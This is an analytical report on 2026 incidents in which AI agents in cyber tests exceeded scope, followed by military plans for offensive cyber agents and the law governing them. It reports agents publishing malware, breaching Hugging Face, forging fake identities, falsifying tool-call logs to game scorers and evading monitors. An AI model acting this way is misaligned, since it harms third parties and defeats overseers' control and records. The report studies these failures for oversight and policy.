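Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The agent used credentials from one of these systems, which belonged to a security company, to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

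The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern because this was the newest of the three models, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The review also missed a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January. Anthropic discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company says its first search, which it had delegated to AI agents, overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

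In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that by September the company was most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5. The later view fits the evidence better, because the false prompt explains why the model started but not why it kept going to such lengths after it had identified the danger.

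### AISI's tests with open internet access

AISI ran its tests from 25 to 28 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled some of the models' safeguards. According to Out-Law, the agents had no explicit instructions about what not to do online.

The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The attempts failed, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).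 Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

Agents went out of scope in 8 percent of AISI's runs, but Anthropic's first review found such behaviour in 0.004 percent. AISI's rate is about 2,000 times higher, even though Mythos 5 appears in both. AISI ran two challenges with open internet access, while Anthropic searched a large and varied collection of tests. A supplier's low overall rate is therefore weak evidence of how its model will behave on a hard task with an open connection.

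Out-Law mentions that some commentators suspected the developers of staging incidents to advertise their products. This is hard to believe about the Hugging Face breach, because the victim disclosed it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

### Late detection

OpenAI had more than two months of warnings.

- On 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break out to the internet and failed.
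- By 26 May agents had got online, and an internal team noticed around the same time.
- On 27 June a security alert led responders to the agents' message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared software store. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.
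- On 8 July agents were online again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and did not act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand what contact between agents meant.

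OpenAI then learned of its own role almost by accident. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged agents that were taking control of parts of OpenAI's research network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

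By then the attack had been over for a week. On 12 July, many of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, including all those that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked the agents out the next day. Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the few ethical doubts that agents expressed ended the attack.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. AISI, by contrast, detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily.

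### Pauses and new monitoring

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Anthropic had halted its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. The incidents also led to a temporary halt in AI training, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

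OpenAI is also extending its use of monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions. When one of the most severe alerts is raised, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already understood the incident in detail when it made this claim, and GPT-6 Astra has since evaded such monitors when told to.

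### Misalignment and poor engineering

The open connection in Anthropic's tests was an engineering failure. An agent that believes a false statement about its surroundings has made a factual error, and Anthropic had asked for an attack on a simulated company. People and organisations were also at fault for the slow discoveries, because they had alerts, logs or transcripts that could have exposed the problem sooner.

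The Hugging Face attack is much stronger evidence of misalignment. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and many recognised that they were going beyond their instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Opus 4.7's decision to continue against a real company is also evidence of misalignment, even though a misconfiguration had put the company within reach. So are the fake identities in AISI's test. AISI should have set clearer limits, but few people would need a written rule to know not to deceive a stranger into accepting malicious code.

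Coordination is harder to classify. OpenAI helped create the conditions for it by rewarding cooperation in training and leaving the agents a shared place to write. But the agents used that place to organise an attack they knew was unauthorised. Coordination made the misalignment more dangerous because a discovery by one agent became available to hundreds.

The agents used means their operators did not intend to pursue goals the operators had set. This is not evidence that they had ambitions of their own. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on the test. It remains unknown how far the agents would have gone. According to The Decoder, METR had recommended that inquiries into such incidents ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, but this question was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

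### What carries over to military agents

These results may not apply elsewhere, mainly because the safeguards were missing. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how an agent that fills in travel forms on GenAI.mil would behave.

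They are more relevant to agents that armed forces want for attacking enemy networks. Operators would have to remove or loosen a filter that blocks cyberattacks, because it would stop such an agent from doing its job. They would also want the agent to be persistent, a quality OpenAI had trained into its research model. For a large group of agents, even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, it would leave about seven, and a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

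A commander may also give an agent an impossible task, such as disabling a radar that, unknown to anyone on the staff, has no network connection. A persistent agent might then attack the civilian firm that maintains the radar, without authorisation. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. Limiting how long an agent may keep trying and letting it report failure without penalty would reduce this risk.

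A closed network doesn't remove the danger. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents got out through a service they needed for their work. A shared file store or software library could give agents a similar way out of a classified network. Even if none of them got out, agents on separate missions could use it to exchange messages.

Anthropic's misconfiguration could easily recur on the practice networks that contractors build for armed forces, where one open connection could let an agent attack real systems during an exercise. The prompt should list the systems in scope, and someone should test the connection before each exercise.

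Late discovery would probably have worse consequences between states. OpenAI's agents worked partly through a server and an account belonging to uninvolved third parties, so a victim could have blamed the wrong organisation. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out what had happened by sharing what they knew. A government that found a foreign military's agent in its power company's network might not believe that the agent had acted without orders.

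Investigators would also need trustworthy records. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified tool calls, so that the log showed one command while the machine ran another. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, and they were easy to spot. An armed force should still record its agents' actions on a system that the agents cannot reach.

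## Offensive cyber agents: abilities and military plans

Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but the US Army now wants agents that attack foreign networks on command, with very little supervision. Current models can carry out much of such an attack on weakly defended networks. It is less clear whether they can do so undetected or whether operators could call them back.

### The parts of an attack

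An agent that attacks a network has six jobs:

- **Survey:** find out which computers, programs and accounts the network has.
- **Gain access:** get into a first machine or account without permission.
- **Move:** go from there to other machines until it reaches the target.
- **Produce an effect:** copy data, or alter, disable or delete something.
- **Report:** tell its operators what it has done.
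- **Stop:** end its activity when the job is finished or the operators cancel it.

In 2016, before language models could do such work, programs in a contest run by DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, repaired flaws in their own software and exploited flaws in their rivals' without human help. They could handle only the file formats and types of flaw used in the contest, according to *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. Language models handle unfamiliar software much better.

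AISI tests AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The agent starts with access to one machine. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from an initial survey of the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

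By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by that much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. GPT-6 Astra has since taken over a harder AISI network, helped by a set-up error.

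The ranges don't test how an agent gets its first access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers more of that step, because its challenges use real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, some of them in widely used products. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

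These results are consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The rating also led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra in August where that work didn't yet meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments and limits on network access. An armed force that wanted to attack a network with a comparable model would have to give it some of the access that OpenAI restricted.

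### The growth of cyber ability

AISI also measures models' 80 percent time horizons on shorter, self-contained hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months.

If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. The factor is 2.8 when D is 8 and 5.9 when D is 4.7.

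The next models exceeded even the faster trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. An eight-hour horizon is 30 times as long, or nearly five doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, models would have reached it in about August 2027. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's eight-hour tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had completed five of the six.

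But six tasks is a very small sample, and AISI has timed few human experts on them. AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark a new trend or a one-off jump. To compare models over time, it also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the two models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

### Defended networks are harder

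AISI's cyber ranges have no defenders, lack common security tools and do not penalise an agent for triggering alerts. On a real network, an alert may lead someone to close the account the agent is using.

If each of 32 steps carries a 5 percent chance of an alert that defenders act on, an agent that succeeds every time on the cyber range would get through a real network undetected about 19 percent of the time (0.95³²). At 1 percent per step, the figure would be 72 percent. Even after an alert, a fast agent might finish before anyone responds.

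Current models seem weak at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests of evasion, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent, although Astra was clearly better at finding flaws and carrying out long attacks. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The best-known real case involved an older model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Dotterrer and colleagues call the attack "fully automated", which overstates the automation if people did the rest. The agents made mistakes in reasoning and method but got into several networks using freely available security tools.

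Dotterrer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents are not capable enough for real operations. The campaign is consistent with this, because a spy who tries 30 organisations can settle for the few he gets into, while a commander who needs to disable a particular radar cannot switch to an easier target.

Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers were using its model. Developers can't monitor open-weight models this way, because anyone can download and run them privately. These models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in AISI's 2025 evaluations, and the gap later narrowed. AISI cautions that they may not match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

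### ECHOTRIBBLE

ECHOTRIBBLE is the US Army's plan for agents that hunt down targets in computer networks. US Army Cyber Command runs it with its own technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a non-profit in Georgia. Public notices describe part of the plan, and The Intercept reported more in October 2026 from documents it had obtained.

*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that public material on the project calls for a tool that moves through infrastructure by itself, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. In an example on the Army's slides, the software lands on a laptop, finds other devices nearby and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

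The documents seen by The Intercept state that offensive missions are the main focus, though the wording above could also describe a defensive tool. They also state that neutralising a target can mean disabling or deleting it. According to Help Net Security's summary of the documents, the agents should report back as little as possible, hide any transmissions they make, and destroy themselves afterwards, ideally before the victim notices. Operators would set triggers beforehand that determine what the agents attack and where.

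The programme is at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 proposals, five presented theirs in early October, and the organisers chose one on 8 October without naming the company. A contract was still to follow. According to the slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. That schedule looks unrealistic unless the company already had most of the tool.

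It isn't publicly known which model the agents would use, whether a working version exists, or what would keep them within their assigned scope. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing unintended damage.

The requirements may also be hard to meet together. The strongest models run in data centres, which an agent on an air-gapped network can't reach. It would have to bring a smaller and probably much less capable model, or find a powerful enough computer on the enemy's network. The second option is plausible, since Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* mentions Anthropic experiments in which agents set up models on different hardware and copied themselves across a network. But AISI's results came from large models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so they are a poor guide to what a lightweight agent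 could do alone.

### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command has agents working on the Pentagon's own networks. Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people formed in April 2026, builds and trains them for particular jobs, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. By the summer the command had an agentic red team, which plays the attacker to test defences, and 17 "agentic mission elements", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The task force has avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost, so test results for Mythos Preview or Astra don't show what its agents can do.

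The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in the summer that people were responsible for all risk: "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." He prefaced this with "right now, today", so it describes current practice, not a permanent ban. In October he said that people still safeguarded all the agents' work, but that the command would gradually give agents more autonomy as they proved themselves (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)).

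His descriptions of this oversight could fit quite different arrangements. In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), he says humans are "in and on the loop". A person in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. He also told the October audience that every machine team checks in with its human team daily. A daily check can catch bad work and lead to retraining, but an agent could take thousands of actions between checks.

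Eubank said that none of the agents had yet strayed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. This is a good sign, but outsiders can't calculate even an upper limit on the failure rate without the number of runs and a description of the monitoring.

### Cyber Command's tests of oversight

US Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations for all the armed services, is testing different levels of human oversight. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, ruled out full autonomy in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026): "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". The command has not published the levels it is comparing or any results.

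Novotny's promise to keep a human in the loop is compatible with ECHOTRIBBLE's "minimal human oversight" if one officer's approval at launch counts. The officer would then control whether an attack begins, but perhaps not how it proceeds.

Cyber Command also wants to be able to switch between models from any supplier, including open-weight models made in China. This would protect it from disputes like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. But models differ widely in how often they exceed their instructions, so the command would need to repeat its oversight tests after every switch.

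### Stealth, copying and recall

Every message an agent sends its operators gives the defender a chance to detect it, but the operators need those messages to learn what it is doing. An agent that reports every 12 hours could attack the wrong system for up to 12 hours before its operators found out. If it then deletes itself and its records, they may never learn what else it damaged.

Rare failures become more likely as an agent copies itself. If one agent makes three copies, as in the Army's example, and each new copy makes three more, there are 1,093 agents after six rounds (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729). If each agent independently went out of scope 0.4 percent of the time, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's test with explicit instructions, the chance that at least one would do so is 1.6 percent with four agents and nearly 99 percent with 1,093. But identical copies may make the same mistake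 together rather than fail independently.

The Army's slides don't show that the copies would keep copying themselves. Capping the number of copies would help limit the spread, but each copy would need an up-to-date count of the others, and they may be unable to communicate on a hostile network. Self-copying software has spread out of control before. In 1988 the Morris worm infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of the internet, within 24 hours.

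Recall means ordering an agent to stop after its release, which requires a connection. An agent on an air-gapped network can't receive the order, and one that is hiding may only rarely check for it. A recall that stops most copies may only delay the problem. If a stop order reaches 95 percent of the 1,093 agents, about 55 remain. If each of those makes three copies and the new copies do the same, the next three rounds add 165, 495 and 1,485 agents.

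Operators could instead require each agent to receive a regular signal and stop if the signal fails. This is safer, but it doesn't work on an air-gapped network or when stealth rules out frequent contact. An expiry time works without a connection. Ordinary code, which the model can't change, would shut down every copy after, say, 48 hours. Expiry limits how long an error can continue, but it can't restore files the agent has already deleted.

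An agent may also reach its target through somebody else's computers. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked The Intercept whether an agent might pass through an American water utility because the adversary had hidden equipment there, and "take that down too". Triggers that identify the target don't prevent this unless the operators also restrict the agent's route.

Novotny argues that existing military rules already deal with civilian targets, and that his operators know about hospitals and schools before they begin. This helps with systems that planners can list, but less when an air-defence unit and a hospital rent space on the same server, which the agent may discover only after it enters. William Marcellino of the research organisation RAND doubts that current public AI has the judgement for such situations. He told The Intercept that the military trusts a 19-year-old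 corporal with live ammunition partly because the corporal knows enough about the world to recognise what he shouldn't do.

### The military case for autonomy

An agent may still choose targets better than a conventional worm, which attacks every machine that fits its programmed criteria. An agent could read the files on a server, recognise that it belongs to a hospital and leave. On an air-gapped network, no human operator is available to make that choice. Nobody has published a test of whether agents make it reliably, but the possible advantage over worms is a fair reason to run one.

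The case for autonomy is stronger in defence. The agents at Hugging Face gained wide control in less than 13 hours, so a security team that went home in the evening could have missed much of the attack. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, a senior Army communications officer, said the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, wants to be ready for thousands of autonomous attacks at once. If each needed ten minutes of a person's attention, 3,000 attacks would take 500 hours.

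Breaking Defense reports that after a wargame with technology companies, Eubank told reporters the main lesson was that the Army must decide how much risk it will accept from agents. The Army's first step is Project Griffin, a pilot to build agents that respond to threats on its networks. It chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the work, worth a combined $2.6 million (ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*). Pugh told AFCEA that the agents would at first respond with a human operator and might later respond by themselves.

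Defenders also avoid most of the problems of controlling an agent during an attack. They own the network and don't need the agent to hide from them, so they can keep its logs, limit its copies, disconnect it and restore a machine that it wrongly shut down.

False alarms are the main danger. Pugh said that the Army's monitoring system, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90 percent, but he did not give a false-alarm rate. Suppose that 1,000 of a million events on a network are malicious, and that the system catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would raise 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. An agent that disconnected a computer after every alert would cut off about 11 harmless computers for each compromised one, and an enemy could try to trigger more false alarms. The Army could begin by letting agents take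 only steps that are quick to reverse, such as blocking one connection for ten minutes, and having a person decide whether to shut down a server that troops depend on.

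## Legal authority and rules of engagement for agents that attack

The Army can let an agent disconnect a computer on its own network, but an agent that breaks into someone else's network needs authority from much higher up. US law is fairly clear about who can give that authority. It is much less clear about what that authority covers when an agent chooses its own way to the target.

### Who may order an attack

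Two parts of the US Code govern secret operations abroad. Title 10 covers the armed forces, and Title 50 covers intelligence and covert action. Section 394 of Title 10, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, directs the defense secretary to prepare cyber operations and conduct them "when appropriately authorized to do so". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, an earlier law affirms that the Pentagon may attack in cyberspace "upon direction by the President", under the same legal rules that apply to physical force.

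Covert action has stricter requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* defines it as an activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to keep the US role hidden. The president must approve it in a written finding and inform the intelligence committees of Congress. But the definition excludes traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress classed clandestine military cyber operations as a traditional military activity. Cyber Command can therefore attack a foreign server secretly without a finding. According to FindLaw's copy of section 394, the operation must still have a permitted purpose, such as carrying out an approved military plan or defending US networks.

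Whether an operation is labelled military activity or intelligence collection determines who must approve it beforehand and who is told about it afterwards. Watford (2023) argues in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* that the two are hard to tell apart in cyberspace. An agent makes the distinction harder to draw because it may copy files to learn about a network and start deleting them a minute later, without anyone deciding that collection has become attack.

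Before 2018, offensive cyber operations needed the president's approval, according to C4ISRNET's *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020). President Trump then signed a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, which lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, used that phrase in a 2020 speech quoted in CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. The Biden administration planned a revision that would let other agencies formally dispute operations that worried them. The State Department might well object to an attack routed through a friendly country, but it could do so only if someone knew the route in advance.

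Congress mostly learns of operations afterwards. Section 395 of Title 10 requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours. An operation can count as sensitive because of the risk of collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §395*. If the agent picks its own route, officials can only guess at these risks. If it also reports little, the notice to Congress may leave out the most important damage.

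### What an approval contains

The government doesn't publish its approvals for cyber attacks. Judging by approvals for air strikes, they probably name the target, the intended effect, the time period and the acceptable harm to civilians. Human operators decide the rest, including the route, and can call their headquarters if they find something unexpected.

Rules of engagement add limits on when and how a force may act. Under the US standing rules, commanders always have the right and duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. They need mission-specific authority to use force for other purposes. The sections of the rules on cyber operations are classified.

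Self-defence is a reasonable basis for blocking an intruder's connection, but a much riskier one for letting an agent attack the computer the intrusion came from. That computer may belong to a bystander, as one server used in the Hugging Face breach did.

### Directive 3000.09 and its exclusion of cyber capabilities

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The system's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding to release a weapon in a particular area for a particular time, so a person doesn't have to approve each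 shot.

Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it meets an exemption, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. One exemption covers supervised defences, such as a ship's close-in gun, against attacks that arrive too fast for people to respond to. Garamone (2023) notes in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

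The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, although an agent that finds and disables servers by itself seems to fit the definition. So a drone that chose its own targets would normally need the senior review, but ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would not. The exclusion also exempts cyber agents from a useful engineering requirement that a weapon finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. A cyber agent that can copy itself needs such a limit at least as much as a drone does.

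On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees, but not the public, within 30 days of changing the directive. Another law requires yearly reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. If those reports follow the directive's scope, they will leave out cyber agents too.

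CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to include software that selects targets and commands weapons. Its version would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to "a kill or to destruction", which could include some cyber agents, though the CSIS paper is mainly about drones. An article in Just Security favours tighter definitions over a complete rewrite. The most important question for offensive cyber agents is whether the revision keeps the exclusion.

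NSPM-11 may also restrict these agents because, according to CSIS, it requires controllability, the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and correct them. An agent designed to hide its transmissions and report as little as possible would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

### The law of targeting when software chooses its route

The US government accepts that the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations. The detailed targeting rules apply to "attacks", and many lawyers limit that word to operations likely to injure people or damage objects. They disagree about whether deleting data counts as an attack. If it doesn't, most of the rules below wouldn't apply to an agent that erased a company's records in wartime.

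**Distinction** means attacking only military objectives. If an air-defence unit shares a server with a hospital, the military use can make the server a lawful target, but the hospital's data and services still need protection.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. With an agent, planners have to consider every route it might take:

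expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Here p is the chance that the agent takes a route, and h is the civilian harm if it does. Suppose the agent has a 90 percent chance of staying on military networks and harming no civilians, an 8 percent chance of going through a hosting company and cutting off 5,000 customers for an hour, and a 2 percent chance of going through a water utility and leaving 100,000 people without water for a day. The hosting route contributes 400 person-hours of expected disruption and the water route 48,000. The water route is the least likely but accounts for more than 99 percent of the total, so blocking it in advance would remove nearly all the expected harm.

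In practice nobody would know these probabilities, and the law has no formula for what counts as "excessive". But an assessment made before launch covers only the routes that planners thought of.

**Precautions** include verifying the target, choosing the means that will do the least harm to civilians, and cancelling or suspending an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Nobody can recall an agent on an air-gapped network, so the agent would have to recognise the mistake and stop. A commander who can't show that the agent does this reliably has a weak claim to have taken feasible precautions.

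**Weapons review** comes before any mission. Lawyers examine whether a force can direct a new weapon at a specific military target and limit the weapon's effects. The United States conducts such reviews as a matter of policy, although it hasn't joined the 1977 treaty that requires them. A review of an agent may soon be outdated, because a new model, tool or set of instructions can change how the agent behaves. Cyber Command wants to swap models freely, so it would have to decide which swaps need another review.

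### An enemy server behind a water utility

Suppose the United States is at war with country A. The defense secretary approves an attack on one of A's air-defense servers. The order permits an agent to delete the server's tracking data within 48 hours but doesn't specify a route to the server. A has secretly connected the server to equipment inside a water utility in country B, which is neutral.

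| What happens | Does the approval cover it? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| A commander releases the agent | Yes | The secretary and the commander |
| The agent surveys A's network and finds no way in | Probably, as preparation | The commander |
| It breaks into B's water utility | Not expressly | The US government to B, and the commander at home |
| It restarts a utility computer, and staff can't see their pumps for six hours | No | The US government to B, and anyone at home who should have foreseen it |
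| It reaches the server and deletes the tracking data | Yes, as to target and effect | The secretary and the commander |
| It erases its traces, including the utility's logs | No | The same people as for the break-in, with less evidence |

A commander might argue that permission to attack the server implied permission to use any route to it. That argument is more plausible for traffic that only crosses B's cables than for a break-in at a utility. The official who approved the order considered the harm to one military server and had no reason to consider B's water supply.

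Governments disagree about whether the break-in alone would be unlawful. France holds that a cyber intrusion can violate a country's sovereignty. The United Kingdom doesn't recognise a separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace. Ney said in his 2020 speech that there wasn't enough consistent state practice to conclude that international law generally prohibits such operations without consent. But B is neutral, and losing sight of the pumps for six hours could affect its population, so B would have a stronger complaint than if the spying had disrupted nothing.

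If the operation broke international law, the United States couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and B could demand that the United States stop and pay for the damage. Holding an individual responsible is harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and perhaps nobody knew about the utility. A charge of negligence would depend on what the commander should have foreseen. After the incidents of July 2026, a commander could hardly claim that they couldn't have foreseen an agent leaving its assigned scope.

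### Existing rules or limits that software can check

Brigadier General Novotny of Cyber Command thinks existing military rules can protect civilian systems without new policies for AI. His command knows what it may and may not do, he told Axios, "and then we prove it out" by making sure the model stays within those limits. His legal argument is strong because the duties fall on commanders whatever tool they use, and existing rules already bar commanders from releasing an agent they can't direct at a military target.

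It is hard to verify that an agent will follow its rules of engagement, because ordinary software can't check an instruction such as "avoid civilian infrastructure" while the agent is running. Compliance therefore depends on the model's judgment. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra went out of scope much less often when its instructions were more explicit, but it still did so sometimes.

A stricter approval would set limits that conventional code could check before each tool call. For the server in country A, it might contain these:

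- **Target:** one server, which the agent must identify by two independent features before changing anything.
- **Network:** a list of A's military address ranges, with every other connection blocked.
- **Effect:** permission to read files and delete the tracking data, but not to restart machines or change accounts.
- **Time:** shutdown after 48 hours.

With these limits, the code would block the agent's connection to the utility. The mission would fail unless the secretary approved the new route, and the aircraft that depended on the mission might already be in danger by the time approval came. That is a real drawback, but the limits leave the decision about B's water supply with a person who can be held accountable for it.

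Attackers have used similar limits before. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Its code launched the physical attack only where it found a particular set of equipment, and it included a date after which the worm would stop spreading. These limits contained the physical damage much better than the spread, which reached about 100,000 computers.

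Checkable limits can't replace legal judgment. A server shared with a hospital could pass all four checks, and no code can decide whether harm is excessive. The enemy might also tamper with checks that run on enemy computers. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* warns against relying on technical safeguards alone, because a highly capable cyber agent is built to defeat safeguards. It recommends executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment for high-risk operations. That assessment could supply the limits for the code to enforce. According to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a 2026 presidential memorandum on cybercrime already requires participating companies to get express written government approval before they conduct "Cyber Effects Operations".

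### The Army's idea of more autonomy in wartime

The U.S. Army is considering whether an agent's freedom to act should depend on circumstances. On 27 April 2026 it brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise, AI TTX 2.0. Their companies included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, set in 2027, an adversary in the Indo-Pacific uses AI to attack Army networks continuously, faster than human defenders can respond.

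Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, said after the AI cyber wargame that "perhaps there's a different risk appetite" in a conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Eubank's staff at Army Cyber Command began work on a "risk acceptance continuum", which would set how much autonomy agents get as the threat grows, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

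The exercise didn't test whether more autonomy works, because the executives suggested responses and answered officers' questions, and nobody simulated the fighting in detail. Many of the executives' companies sell the products the Army might buy. The Army planned to try some existing tools within 30 to 90 days, which could produce better evidence.

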